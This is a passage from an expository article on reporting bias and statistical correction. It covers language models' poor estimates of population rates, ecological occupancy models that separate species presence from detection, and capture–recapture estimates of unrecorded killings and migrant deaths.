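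Post-training is a less likely cause. Plečko and colleagues found that post-trained models did at least as well as their base versions on the 94 harder tasks. Training models to be careful about sensitive groups does not explain much either, since most models scored only slightly lower on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race than on the other 51.

Distributions with many possible outcomes may also be hard for a model to learn. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which *k* words are equally likely to come next. Storing each such distribution takes about *k* times as much of the model's capacity as storing one with a single possible word, and the model initially learns it more slowly.

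Zucchet and colleagues trained a small language model on text generated from known word frequencies. Among contexts that were equally common in training, the model did worse on those with more possible next words, and it gave some probability to words that never came next. They found a similar pattern in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, using the 13-billion-parameter version as a stand-in for the true distribution.

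This difficulty should be small for the benchmark's harder tasks, because a yes-or-no question has only two outcomes, yet scores were lowest on those tasks. It could still matter indirectly, because the model has to combine information from sentences that could continue in thousands of ways. Training text rarely contains a question such as whether a 16-year-old has used marijuana, followed by a yes or no.

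### Training on complete records

Plečko and colleagues ran one experiment that largely removed reporting bias. They sampled people from the national drug-use survey and had Gemma 3, an open model from Google, write 2,500 short stories about them. Each story had to mention every recorded fact once, including that someone had not smoked or had never tried heroin. They made another 2,500 stories from one of the health surveys, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on each set.

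The stories contained enough information for reasonable estimates. If 250 of them described people in one age group, counting the drug users would give a rate with a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points. But the models learned little. On direct questions about drug use, Llama improved on 6 of the 10 simpler tasks and Mistral on 3. Both scored 0, the minimum, on every harder task before and after the training, so the scores may have missed small gains. Estimates from answer probabilities hardly improved. Results for the health survey were mixed, and some scores fell sharply.

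Complete and representative records were therefore not enough to teach these models the rates. This is evidence that reporting bias is not the only problem, but both models are small and old, and 2,500 stories are very little text compared with a pretraining corpus. The experiment also had no comparison group trained on biased stories, so it cannot show how much harm reporting bias does.

### How to tell the explanations apart

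To isolate the effect of reporting bias, researchers could invent a population with known rates and train identical small models from scratch on two corpora of equal size. One corpus would record every fact about everyone, and the other would mention some facts selectively, such as smoking much more often for smokers than for non-smokers. Any consistent difference between the two models' answers would be due to reporting bias. Any errors by the model trained on complete records would have to come from learning or from how the questions were asked.

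Researchers could then ask each model the same questions in both of the ways the benchmark uses, to measure how the way of asking affects the answers. Repeating the test after post-training would show whether that training shifts the answers. They could also vary the number of possible outcomes while keeping the amount of text about each group the same. If errors grew with the number of outcomes even when the records were complete, this would indicate that the distributions themselves are hard to learn.

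The direction of existing models' errors can provide evidence about their cause. A model that spreads its probability too evenly will overestimate rare things and underestimate common ones, whether or not people like to write about them. Reporting bias should produce overestimates of whatever people write about most. The inflated depression scores fit both explanations, because severe depression is uncommon and people write about it more than about feeling fine.

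A better test would use pairs of things that are equally common but get different amounts of coverage, such as Delta and Southwest, which had equal survey shares but very different numbers of web pages. If a model consistently gave the higher estimate to the one with more coverage, spreading probability too evenly could not explain the difference.

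## How do ecologists separate presence from detection?

Almost every measurement of reporting bias so far has needed an independent count, such as a death register or a national survey. Ecologists seldom have one. If a surveyor listens at a pond for three minutes and hears no toads, either the pond has none or they were silent. In *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) showed that surveyors' records from repeated visits to the same ponds can be enough to estimate both the share of ponds with toads and the chance of hearing them.

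A pond where someone has heard toads has them, so another visit there tests how easy they are to hear. If surveyors hear toads again at only 30% of such ponds, they probably also miss them on about 70% of visits to other ponds that have toads.

### A hidden presence and a chance of finding it

The occupancy model divides the landscape into sites. Each site has a hidden value z, which is 1 if the species is present and 0 if it is absent. The probability that z is 1 is ψ (psi), which is also the expected share of sites that hold the species. A visit is one separate attempt to find the species at a site. If the species is present, each visit finds it with probability p, the detection probability, and if it is absent, no visit finds it.

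To estimate ψ and p, an analyst works out how probable the surveyors' results would be for any given pair of values. This probability is the likelihood. Suppose the surveyors visit a site three times and find the species on the first and third visits. The species must be present, so the likelihood for this site is

ψ × p × (1 − p) × p.

Here ψ is the probability that the site holds the species, and the other terms are the probabilities of finding it, missing it and finding it again. If the surveyors never find it, there are two possible explanations, and the likelihood adds their probabilities:

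ψ × (1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ).

The first term is the probability that the species is present but all three visits miss it, and the second is the probability that the species is absent. The analyst multiplies the likelihoods for all the sites, and a computer searches for the values of ψ and p that make the product largest.

Suppose ψ is 0.4 and p is 0.3. Three visits to an occupied site all miss the species with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. Surveyors therefore find it at 0.4 × 0.657, or 26%, of the sites, although it lives at 40% of them. The other 74% are the 60% that are empty and the 14% where every visit missed the species. Dividing the unrounded shares, 0.137 by 0.737, gives a 19% chance that a site with no detections holds the species. Taylor-Rodríguez, Womack and colleagues (2015), in *Intrinsic Bayesian Analysis for Occupancy Models*, use this calculation to repeatedly draw a value of z for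 each such site while fitting the model.

Both probabilities can depend on known conditions. MacKenzie and colleagues let ψ vary with wetland type and p with air temperature, using logistic regression to keep every estimate between 0 and 1. Sites can also have different numbers of visits, because a missed visit adds no term to the likelihood.

### Why repeated visits help

One visit to each site finds the species at a fraction ψ × p of the sites, which is 12% in the example. Other pairs of ψ and p also give 12%, and the table shows two of them. Each row gives the expected results of visiting 1,000 sites three times each.

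| ψ | p | Sites with a detection on any one visit | No detections in three visits | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 120 | 737 | 176 | 76 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 120 | 691 | 260 | 46 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 120 | 880 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Ecologists need repeat visits to tell these three landscapes apart, however many sites they survey. In the first landscape, a second visit finds the species again at 36 of the 120 sites where the first visit found it, so p is 36/120, or 0.3. Dividing 120 by 0.3 gives 400 occupied sites. In the second landscape, the second visit finds the species again at 18 of the 120 sites, so p is 0.15 and 800 sites are occupied.

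Real surveys have fewer sites, so chance matters more. MacKenzie and colleagues simulated 243 combinations of conditions, with 20 to 60 sites, 500 times each. The estimates of ψ were reasonably accurate on average when p was at least 0.3 with five or more visits, or at least 0.5 with only two. When detections are very rare, the model can't reliably distinguish an empty site from one where everyone missed the species, and its estimate of occupancy can rise to 100%. MacKenzie and colleagues advise distrusting estimates near 100% if p is below 0.15 and there were fewer than seven visits.

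They also tried the model on records from Frogwatch USA, whose volunteers listened for frogs and toads at wetlands around Washington and Baltimore in 2000. The analysis covered 29 wetlands, each visited about nine times on average. Volunteers heard American toads at 10 of them (34%), and the model estimated that 49% had toads. The standard error was about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about a quarter to three-quarters. Spring peepers, which are small frogs, were easier to detect. Volunteers heard them at 83% of the wetlands, and the model's estimate was 85%. The volunteers chose the wetlands themselves, so the estimates may not hold for the region as a whole, and repeated visits can't correct for unrepresentative sites.

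Revisiting every site is expensive, but MacKenzie and colleagues suggest that surveyors could revisit only some of them and use the resulting estimate of the detection probability, p, for the rest. This works if the revisited sites are typical or if the analyst can account for how they differ.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The basic model relies on four assumptions. The species does not arrive or leave between visits, the result of one visit does not affect another, detection varies only with conditions that the analyst knows, and nobody records the species where it is absent. For two visits and a constant p, the estimate has a simple form that shows what each failure does:

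estimated ψ = (share of sites with a detection on an average visit)² ÷ (share with detections on both visits).

When the assumptions hold in the example, this is 0.12² ÷ 0.036, or 0.4. The table breaks one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Detection on an average visit (%) | Detections on both visits (%) | Estimated occupancy (%) | True occupancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 12 | 3.6 | 40 | 40 |
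| The animals use 40% of sites but are away half the time | 6 | 0.9 | 40 | 20 at any moment |
| A find on the first visit doubles the chance of another on the second | 13.8 | 7.2 | 26 | 40 |
| Detection is 5% at half the occupied sites and 55% at the rest | 12 | 6.1 | 24 | 40 |
| 5% of visits to empty sites produce a false record | 15 | 3.75 | 60 | 40 |

When animals come and go between visits, the model treats their absences as missed detections. It then estimates how many sites the animals ever use, which may be what an ecologist wants to know, but this is twice the number occupied at any moment. The Peregrine Fund's *Applied Raptor Ecology* describes a more common version, in which a nest fails and the adults leave or become harder to see. Observers then find fewer birds on later visits, and the model can overestimate occupancy. MacKenzie and colleagues reduced this problem by using only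 the part of the year between the first and last dates on which anyone heard the species. For longer studies, *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* (2003) extends the model to estimate how often sites gain or lose a species between seasons.

Visits that influence each other usually cause the opposite error. A surveyor who remembers which reeds the toads were in will find them again too easily, which makes the estimate of p too high and the estimate of ψ too low. Repeating counts on the same night to save travel can have the same effect. MacKenzie and colleagues suggest two or more three-minute counts at a pond in one night, but toads that are silent during one count may well be silent during the next.

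Differences in detection between sites also lower the estimate. The sites where the species is easy to find supply most of the repeat detections, so the model concludes that it is easy to find everywhere. Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen (2022), in *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity*, proved that ignoring such differences leads to an underestimate in large samples. In their version for counts of animals, the estimate is roughly the true occupancy multiplied by

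1 ÷ (1 + 0.5σ² ÷ (e^μ − 1 − μ)),

where μ is the average number of detections expected at an occupied site over the whole survey and σ² is how much that number varies between sites. If both are 1, the estimate is only about 59% of the true value. If μ is 3 and σ² is still 1, it is about 97%. More visits can therefore make up for some unevenness in detection.

Differences in how likely a species is to be present from place to place cause less trouble. Hwang and colleagues found that a model that ignores these differences can still estimate average occupancy correctly, as long as the differences are unrelated to how easy the species is to detect. The model overestimates occupancy if the species is easier to detect where it is more likely to be present, and underestimates occupancy if the species is harder to detect there.

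Repeated visits make ψ identifiable only with an assumption about how p varies between sites. An analyst who lets p vary must choose a mathematical form for the variation, and the data may not show which form is right. With two visits, the landscape in the fourth row of the table gives exactly the same results as one where 24% of sites are occupied and p is 0.51 at all of them. More visits rule out some alternatives, but *Site occupancy models with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Royle, 2006) showed that different forms can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of occupancy.

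### False records

In the last row of the table, surveyors would have recorded the species at 26% of sites after two visits, so counting those sites would give too low a figure. The occupancy model's estimate of 60% is too high, and by a larger margin. False records seldom occur twice at the same empty site, so they resemble records of a species that is hard to detect. The model therefore overestimates the number of sites where the species was present but missed.

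Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, call the absence of false positives "the most fundamental assumption" of these models. They add a third quantity, q, the probability that a visit to an empty site produces a false record. Detections no longer prove presence, so a site where surveyors recorded the species on two of three visits, in the same order as before, now has the likelihood

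ψ × p²(1 − p) + (1 − ψ) × q²(1 − q).

Two visits are too few to estimate this model, because they yield only two independent numbers for three unknowns. Even with more visits, there are always two equally good solutions, because swapping p with q and ψ with 1 − ψ leaves the likelihood unchanged. The second solution treats the apparently empty sites as the occupied ones. The analyst has to choose between them by assuming that p > q, meaning that surveyors record the species more often where it is present than where it is absent.

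*Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, Nichols and colleagues, 2011) warns that false positives can cause severe bias, and proposes further models that allow for both false positives and missed detections. Estimation is easier with a second source of evidence that never produces false positives. For example, surveyors might listen for a frog's call at every pond but also try to catch the frog. The ponds where they catch one are certainly occupied, which removes the ambiguity about which group of sites is the occupied one.

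### Can the correction do more harm than good?

Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013) argued in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models* that these models can give unstable estimates. They were studying birds in patches of mature woodland surrounded by pine plantations in southeastern Australia, and reviewers had told them to use occupancy models. Each survey included only two visits to each patch. For the yellow-rumped thornbill, a small songbird, the occupancy estimates varied widely between surveys and included both 0% and 100%.

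The two-visit formula shows how this can happen. With 50 sites, a ψ of 0.4 and a p of 0.3, surveyors should expect repeat detections at fewer than two sites. About one survey in six will have none, and the model will then usually estimate that every site is occupied. One or two repeat detections can be enough to produce a sensible estimate instead.

Welsh and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated surveys in which all the assumptions held. About 5% still produced some estimates of 0% or 100%. When the species was rare, the figure was 48%.

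Welsh and colleagues objected mainly that detection depends on abundance, which nobody knows. Surveyors are more likely to detect a species in a patch with twenty birds than in a patch with one. Counting the birds cannot fix this, because surveyors will miss some in the count too. Welsh and colleagues simulated woodland where occupancy stayed constant but detection became easier as the surrounding pines aged. The occupancy model wrongly found that occupancy rose with the age of the pines. A simpler analysis that treated every undetected species as absent found nearly the same false trend, so they concluded that the occupancy model was not worth the extra effort.

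Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort, MacKenzie and colleagues (2014) replied to Welsh and colleagues in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*. They traced some of the strange estimates to software. In 120 of the simulations in Welsh and colleagues' first set, the program estimated zero occupancy everywhere even though the data contained detections, which is impossible for a correct maximum-likelihood estimate. Another program, written for occupancy models, never made this error and found the best solution at the first attempt in 98.5% of cases.

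Small samples give imprecise estimates. With 55 sites, two visits and a true occupancy of 40%, the occupancy model's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 22 percentage points, compared with 13 for the simpler analysis. With 165 sites, both had errors of about 10 points. In a second scenario, 80% of sites were occupied but the species was harder to detect. With two visits, the simpler analysis gave essentially the same estimates as in the first scenario, so it was badly wrong, and its results gave no sign of the error. This happened because the simpler analysis estimates where people are likely to find the species, which depends on both presence and detection.

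Guillera-Arroita and colleagues argued that Welsh and colleagues' test of abundance was an extreme case. In the patches with the youngest pines, more than a fifth of occupied sites had a detection probability below 5%, and about another fifth had one above 61%. Applying the two-visit formula to each group of patches separately shows why the two analyses agreed. The table gives each estimate as a percentage of true occupancy.

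| Age of surrounding pines | Average detection probability | Occupancy model (%) | Treating undetected as absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest two groups | 0.33 | 56 | 47 |
| Middle group | 0.50 | 75 | 67 |
| Oldest two groups | 0.83 | 98 | 96 |

Both columns rise steeply although true occupancy is constant, so both analyses show a false trend. The occupancy model would have scored 100% in each row if detection had been the same at every site within a group. It was still slightly more accurate than the simpler analysis, and it was clearly better when Guillera-Arroita and colleagues repeated the simulation with the same averages but less variation around them.

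Royle's result means that survey data may not show how much detection varies in nature, but the direction of the resulting error is predictable. If the other assumptions hold and there are enough sites, unexplained differences in detection make the occupancy model's estimate too low, though never lower than the uncorrected figure, which is the share of sites with detections. Among otherwise similar sites, correcting is therefore at least as accurate as not correcting. This reasoning does not apply to small samples, where Welsh and colleagues' warning about instability still holds, or to data with false records, which can push the corrected estimate well above the truth.

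A confidence interval does not necessarily reveal the problem. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues criticise the simpler analysis for giving narrow intervals around the wrong value, and defend wide intervals as correctly showing that the data are insufficient. But the occupancy model can also give narrow intervals around the wrong value when the sample is large and detection varies in ways the model leaves out.

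Extra visits produce more repeat detections and leave fewer occupied sites undiscovered. According to Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, the best use of a fixed budget usually gives an 85% to 95% chance of finding the species at least once where it is present. If the chance of detecting it on a single visit, p, is 0.3, that takes six to eight visits.

### Records with no absences

Museum specimens and most volunteer records show where someone found a species, but not where people looked for it and failed. These presence-only records can prove that a species occurs somewhere, if the identification is right. If people are equally likely to record the species everywhere, the records can also show where it is more common, but not what share of all places it occupies. If that likelihood varies, the records may not even show where the species is more common, because they could cluster where there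 are more animals or where more people go, such as near a car park.

A partial solution is to use records of related species as evidence that someone was looking. In *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets*, Luza, Alard and Barraquand (2025) did this with 298,389 butterfly records from southwestern France, collected by 504 projects between 2000 and 2023. They divided the region into 90,290 squares of one square kilometre and counted a square as visited in a given month if anyone recorded any butterfly there. If a visited square had no record of the common blue that month, they treated this as a non-detection. Birdwatchers' complete checklists on eBird supply non-detections directly, but here the researchers had to infer them.

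The inference depends on people recording most of the butterflies they see. Luza and colleagues cite a guideline that at least half of the visits should come from surveys of the whole community, and note that 461 of their projects recorded two or more kinds of butterfly. That is a weak test, since a project could record several species and still ignore the most common ones. A visitor who photographs only one rare butterfly also counts as having missed all the others. Visits where people find no butterflies leave no record, so the places with the fewest butterflies may drop out of the data and make occupancy look too high.

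Repeat visits were also scarce. In 2018, the year with the most records, 96.6% of the squares had no visits, 2.5% had records from one month and 0.4% from two. In theory, single visits can separate presence from detection if there are many sites and if presence and detection depend on different known conditions. For example, wind might affect how easy butterflies are to see that day but not whether they live at the site. Luza and colleagues call this approach fragile, and the same condition often affects both presence and detection.

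Newer models also use data from neighbouring places and years, assuming that occupancy there is similar. In earlier simulations, this worked reliably when just 10% of sites had a second visit. Luza and colleagues made the simulations more realistic. The model still worked with very uneven numbers of visits, and with conditions that affected both presence and detection. But when they added large gaps in space and time, its estimates for individual sites moved towards the average, which was too high. The gaps made estimates worse even in places with plenty of data.

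### Adding a structured survey

Another solution is to combine presence-only records with a smaller survey in which surveyors also noted where they did not find a species. Fithian and colleagues did this for Australian eucalypts, using a single model to estimate each species' distribution together with the geographical pattern of recording. The model assumes that this pattern is the same for every species.

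Suppose a survey finds one tree species equally common near a city and far inland, but volunteers have submitted 200 records of it from near the city and 10 from an equal area inland. Volunteers are therefore 20 times as likely to record a given tree near the city. A second species, which nobody has surveyed, has 100 records from near the city and 50 from inland. Dividing the city records by 20 gives 5, compared with 50 inland, so the second species is about ten times as common inland, even though most of its records come from near the city.

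This comparison still works if people prefer recording the second species to the first, as long as the preference is equally strong everywhere. It then multiplies both of the second species' counts by the same factor, which cancels out. The comparison fails if preferences vary from place to place, for instance if city residents ignore a street tree that hikers photograph inland. It also doesn't give the total number of trees of the second species, which would require some survey data on that species or knowledge of how readily people record it.

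Among the 36 eucalypts, pooling the data substantially improved predictions for species with little survey data of their own. A small structured survey can therefore help correct a much larger set of casual records, including records of species the survey missed.

### Neural networks inside the model

The original model relates presence and detection to known conditions through simple equations, which may not capture a bird's preference for moderately wet forest over both dry forest and swamp. *StatEcoNet* (Seo, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2021) replaces these equations with two neural networks. One predicts ψ from features of the site, such as its vegetation, and the other predicts p from features of the visit, such as the time of day. The likelihood is unchanged, so the networks still learn from repeat visits which sites are probably occupied. Training also penalises the use of each feature,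 so that the networks rely on only the most informative ones.

Seo and colleagues tested four occupancy models on simulated data with complicated relationships, covering 1,000 sites visited ten times each. The table shows how closely each model's estimates correlated with the true probabilities.

| Model | Correlation for ψ | Correlation for p | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equations | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4 |
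| One network for both | 0.84 | 0.004 | 30 |
| Decision trees | 0.83 | 0.97 | 320 |
| StatEcoNet | 0.84 | 0.97 | 94 |

The single network estimated presence well but learned almost nothing about detection, so keeping the two parts separate mattered as much as flexibility did.

The test on real birds was less decisive. In surveys of five species at 942 Oregon sites, each visited three times, StatEcoNet predicted new observations best for four species, but the differences were small. Nobody knows which sites had the birds, so the researchers could only check predictions of whether a surveyor would record one. That probability is ψ × p. A model that estimated ψ at double its true value and p at half would predict single visits just as well, so accurate predictions of records are not evidence that a model has separated presence from detection.

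In *Using machine learning to identify nontraditional spatial dependence in occupancy data*, Mohankumar and Hefley (2020) also found that flexible methods helped more in simulations than in practice. Regression trees were clearly the best of the four methods they tried when simulated occupancy changed abruptly from one area to the next. On real records of gazelles in Tanzania, all four were about equally accurate.

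### Presence from a classifier's scores

Many surveys now use automatic cameras and sound recorders, which produce far more material than experts can check. A classifier can score each picture or recording for how likely it is to contain a species. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, use these scores as uncertain evidence rather than counting every score above some threshold as a detection, which would introduce false positives, with the effects described above. Their method, ACORN, also chooses which items an expert should check.

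ACORN first uses all the scores and any expert labels to estimate how scores are distributed among items with the species and items without it. Suppose a recording's score is ten times as common among recordings that contain the bird as among the rest. If p is 0.3, the odds that a recording from an occupied site contains the bird are 0.3 to 0.7 before considering the score and 3 to 0.7 afterwards, a probability of 81%. The score also multiplies the odds that the site is occupied by 0.7 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.7. If ψ is 0.4, the probability that the site is occupied rises from 40% to 71%. Treating the score as a definite detection would have raised it to 100%. Once an expert checks the recording, the expert's label replaces the score as evidence about the site.

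A 2022 model estimated the score distributions and occupancy together. Haucke and colleagues found that this could go wrong because, for most species, recordings or pictures labelled as not containing the species tended to score higher at occupied sites than at apparently empty ones. Some of those labels were mistakes. The occupancy part of the model could then distort the score distributions to fit the pattern across sites, which would change the occupancy estimates. ACORN prevents this by estimating the score distributions first and not letting the occupancy model alter them.

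ACORN chooses what an expert should check next by estimating how much each possible label would reduce uncertainty about which sites are occupied and what affects presence and detection. The most ambiguous recording is not always the most useful one to check, because if an expert has already confirmed the bird at a site, another doubtful recording from there cannot change the conclusion that the site is occupied.

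The researchers tested this on 50 bird species in sound recordings and 25 species in camera-trap pictures. Experts had already labelled both collections, so the researchers could reveal the labels a few at a time and see how quickly the results approached those of an ordinary occupancy model given every label. They measured agreement on each site's probability of occupancy, the ranking of sites, and the conclusions about what affects presence and detection. Before any checking, the average agreement was 0.69 for birds and 0.62 for camera traps, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 and 0.23 without the scores.

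For a typical bird species, each measure reached its target within 75 checks, compared with 175 when experts checked the highest-scoring recordings first. For camera traps, the numbers were 50 and 125. Haucke and colleagues calculate that 75 checks of ten-minute recordings would take 12.5 hours per species, while listening to all 1,302 would take 217 hours. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they take the median for each measure separately, and a species may reach one target quickly and another slowly. However, checking the highest scores first was slightly faster for conclusions about detection in the bird recordings.

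The comparison shows how well ACORN reproduces the results of a full review, not how well either matches the animals' true distribution. If animals move between visits, or detection varies in ways the model omits, the model fitted to fully labelled data will be wrong too. Haucke and colleagues also limited the tests to the most common species in each collection, because the rarest are hard to model even with complete labels.

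## Can unreported events be counted by comparing several sources?

Statisticians can use the overlap between several sources to estimate how many events none of them recorded. This method is called capture–recapture, after the practice of marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Nobody can go back and watch a past shooting or shipwreck, so each source takes the place of an ecologist's repeat visit to a pond. Unlike an occupancy model, which starts with a known number of sites, capture–recapture is used when the total number of events is unknown.

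### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose one newspaper reports 200 attacks in a region in a year, another reports 150, and 60 attacks appear in both. Together the newspapers recorded 290 different attacks (200 + 150 − 60). The first newspaper has 60 of the second's 150 attacks, or 40%, so it probably recorded about 40% of all attacks. If its 200 attacks are 40% of the total, the total is

200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500,

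and both newspapers missed 210.

In *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*, Nichols (2022) traces the formula to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France. In *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that studies killings and other abuses, credits John Graunt with using the approach in the 1600s. Researchers have since used it to count homeless people, undetected errors in computer code and victims of human trafficking.

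The calculation assumes that the first newspaper was as likely to report an attack the second missed as one the second reported, and this assumption is often false.

### Why linked sources hide missing events

Suppose the second newspaper copied reports of 40 attacks from the first instead of finding 40 that the first had missed. It still lists 150 attacks, but the overlap is now 100, so the estimate falls to 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300, although the true total is still 500. Copying has increased the number of attacks that neither newspaper recorded from 210 to 250, but the estimate of that number has dropped from 210 to 50. The first newspaper now seems to have recorded two-thirds of all attacks, because 40 of the reports used to check its coverage were copied from it.

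Large events have the same effect even if newspapers don't copy each other. In the example below, each newspaper independently reports 90% of large attacks and 20% of small ones.

| Attacks | True number | First newspaper | Second newspaper | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Small | 400 | 80 | 80 | 16 | 400 |
| All, analysed together | 500 | 170 | 170 | 97 | 298 |

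The large attacks supply most of the overlap between sources, which makes coverage of the small ones look much better than it is. Sites where a species is easy to find have the same effect. Analysing the two sizes separately gives the right answer here only because nothing but size affects reporting and the analyst knows the size of every recorded attack.

Sources can also focus on different cases. If one group documents killings in the north and another in the south, their lists will share few cases and the estimate will be too high. But Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, report that in HRDAG's experience most links between lists are positive, meaning that a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. This makes estimates too low. Such links can be hard to spot. Gibilisco and Steinberg, in *Strategic Reporting*, model governments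 that consider possible investigations by outside groups when deciding whether to acknowledge illegitimate violence. One source's decision to report can therefore depend on another's even if neither copies the other.

### Measuring the link

An analyst who knows the strength of the link can correct for it. Lum and Ball's model amounts to

events on neither list = θ × (events only on the first × events only on the second) ÷ events on both.

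Here θ (theta) is an odds ratio, the odds of being on the first list for events on the second list divided by the same odds for other events. If the lists are independent, θ is 1. In the copying example θ is 5, so the formula gives 5 × 100 × 50 ÷ 100, or 250 missed attacks, which is correct.

An analyst cannot calculate θ from two lists alone, because one of the four counts needed, the number of attacks on neither list, is unknown. A third list can help. Suppose a third newspaper independently reports 100 of the 500 attacks. Of these, 20 also appear in both of the first two newspapers, 20 in only the first, 10 in only the second, and 50 in neither. The analyst has all four counts for these 100 attacks, so θ is 20 × 50 ÷ (20 × 10), or 5. The analyst must still assume that the first two newspapers are linked just as strongly for the attacks that the third one missed.

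Lum and Ball had only two lists of killings by American police in 2003–2009 and 2011, one from a government database of arrest-related deaths and one from the FBI. The lists shared 1,681 killings, while 1,939 were only on the first and 1,704 only on the second, for a total of 5,324. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had assumed that the lists were independent and estimated 7,427 killings. This was probably too low, because 26 states relied solely on public media to find cases for the first list, and a killing that attracted media attention may also have been more likely to reach the FBI.

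To estimate the strength of the link, Lum and Ball used values from Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where HRDAG had three or more lists of killings. Between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists in each country were positively linked. Applying these values to the American lists raised the estimate to about 10,000, which would mean that nearly half of the killings were on neither list. By the formula, a total of 10,000 corresponds to a θ of about 2.4, while a θ of 3 would give about 11,200. The lists alone are not enough to determine which θ is right, and nobody knows whether American records are linked as strongly as wartime ones. The figures exclude the roughly 30% of jurisdictions that reported no data.

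### Deaths on the Central Mediterranean route

The most detailed recent application is *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026), which studies migrants who died trying to cross the sea from North Africa to Europe. The paper uses records from the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's International Organization for Migration. Between February 2014 and December 2025, the database recorded 1,562 incidents in which a total of 25,712 people died or went missing. In 35% of the incidents one person died, and the largest incident killed 1,022.

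The database names the sources for each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four kinds and treated each kind as a list. The UN and other international organisations reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, charities and other non-governmental groups 17%, and government bodies such as coast guards 11%. These add up to 130%, so at least 70% of the incidents had only one kind of source. The estimate of what everyone missed therefore depends on overlaps between the lists, which occur in only a minority of incidents.

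Their model assumes that each incident belongs to one of several hidden classes. One class might consist mostly of small dinghies that sink far from help, and another of large boats whose sinking brings a response from several agencies. Each class has its own distribution of deaths and its own probability that each kind of source reports an incident. The model infers the classes from which sources reported each incident and how many people died.

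Within a class, the model treats the sources as independent. For example, if the four kinds of source report incidents of some class with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, all four miss an incident with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 45%. If the database holds 110 incidents of this class, about 91 more are probably missing. The model also estimates unrecorded deaths by drawing a number of deaths for each missing incident from the same class. The classes stay the same from year to year, though their mix can change.

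Grouping events into classes works much like analysing large and small attacks separately. Sources that all report large wrecks and all miss small ones look linked across the whole dataset, but may be nearly independent within each class. Some links can remain within a class, though. If journalists copy coast guard statements, for example, the estimated number of events will still be too low.

| | Recorded | Estimated total (95% credible interval) | Share recorded (%) |
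|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal incidents | 1,562 | 2,200–2,591 | 60–71 |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 30,426–39,172 | 66–85 |

If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that between about 4,700 and 13,500 deaths are missing from the database (the 95% credible interval). Most of the missing deaths are estimated to be from 2014 to 2016. The chance that at least one source reported an incident was about 60% for incidents with few deaths and 80% to 90% for larger ones, so the records overstate the average size of an incident. This bias is far smaller than the hundredfold difference between American news coverage of homicides and of deaths from heart disease, probably because the project's staff try to record every death.

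Zens and Sigman also tried merging the UN and charity lists, using regression models, and changing the model's starting assumptions in 108 ways. The estimates of total deaths from the merged lists and the regressions agreed reasonably well, and most of the other starting assumptions gave higher results than the main ones. But all these analyses use the same records, so a fault in those records could affect every estimate.

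The main concern is that one organisation compiled all four lists. The project's staff may have stopped looking once they had a reliable report of an incident, so the database may omit other sources that reported it. Until 2017 they relied mostly on the media and on reports from the organisation's own office in Italy, so changes in the lists partly reflect changes in how the staff worked.

By the two-list formula, omitted sources should make the estimated number of missing incidents too high, though Zens and Sigman argue that they would usually make it too low. If a compiler leaves the second newspaper's name off 30 of the 60 shared attacks in the first example, the second list shrinks to 120 and the overlap to 30, so the estimate becomes 200 × 120 ÷ 30, or 800, instead of 500. Copying lowers the estimate and omitted sources raise it, so the true number of deaths could be above or below the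 interval. Zens and Sigman acknowledge that the error in total deaths could go either way, and they suggest auditing individual incidents to find all the sources that reported them.

Events that hardly any source could record pose a more basic problem. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, show that when recording probabilities vary, models that fit the records equally well can give very different totals, as with occupancy models. They recommend estimating only the number of cases whose chance of appearing on at least one list is above some threshold. A boat that sinks without a distress call, survivors or bodies could fall below any practical threshold. Zens and Sigman's model can account for such boats only to the extent that they resemble the wrecks on record.

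### News reports of conflict

Political scientists have applied the same idea to news. As Nichols describes, Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan (2015) studied 1,443 social conflict events in Africa in 2012, using reports from two news agencies, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse. They estimated from the overlap that the agencies had together reported about 76% of all events, which implies a total of roughly 1,900. The agencies were more likely to report events that were deadly, large or repressed by the government. If both agencies tend to report the same prominent events for reasons the analysis left out, the true coverage is below 76%.

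Many researchers want to know what causes conflict as well as how much there is. Cook, Blas and colleagues, in *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (2017), developed a method for this that uses two incomplete sources. One equation predicts whether an event happens, and each source has its own equation for the chance of missing it. Otherwise, the calculation is the same as in an occupancy model with two visits. It also assumes that there are no false reports and that the sources are independent after accounting for the conditions that affect reporting.

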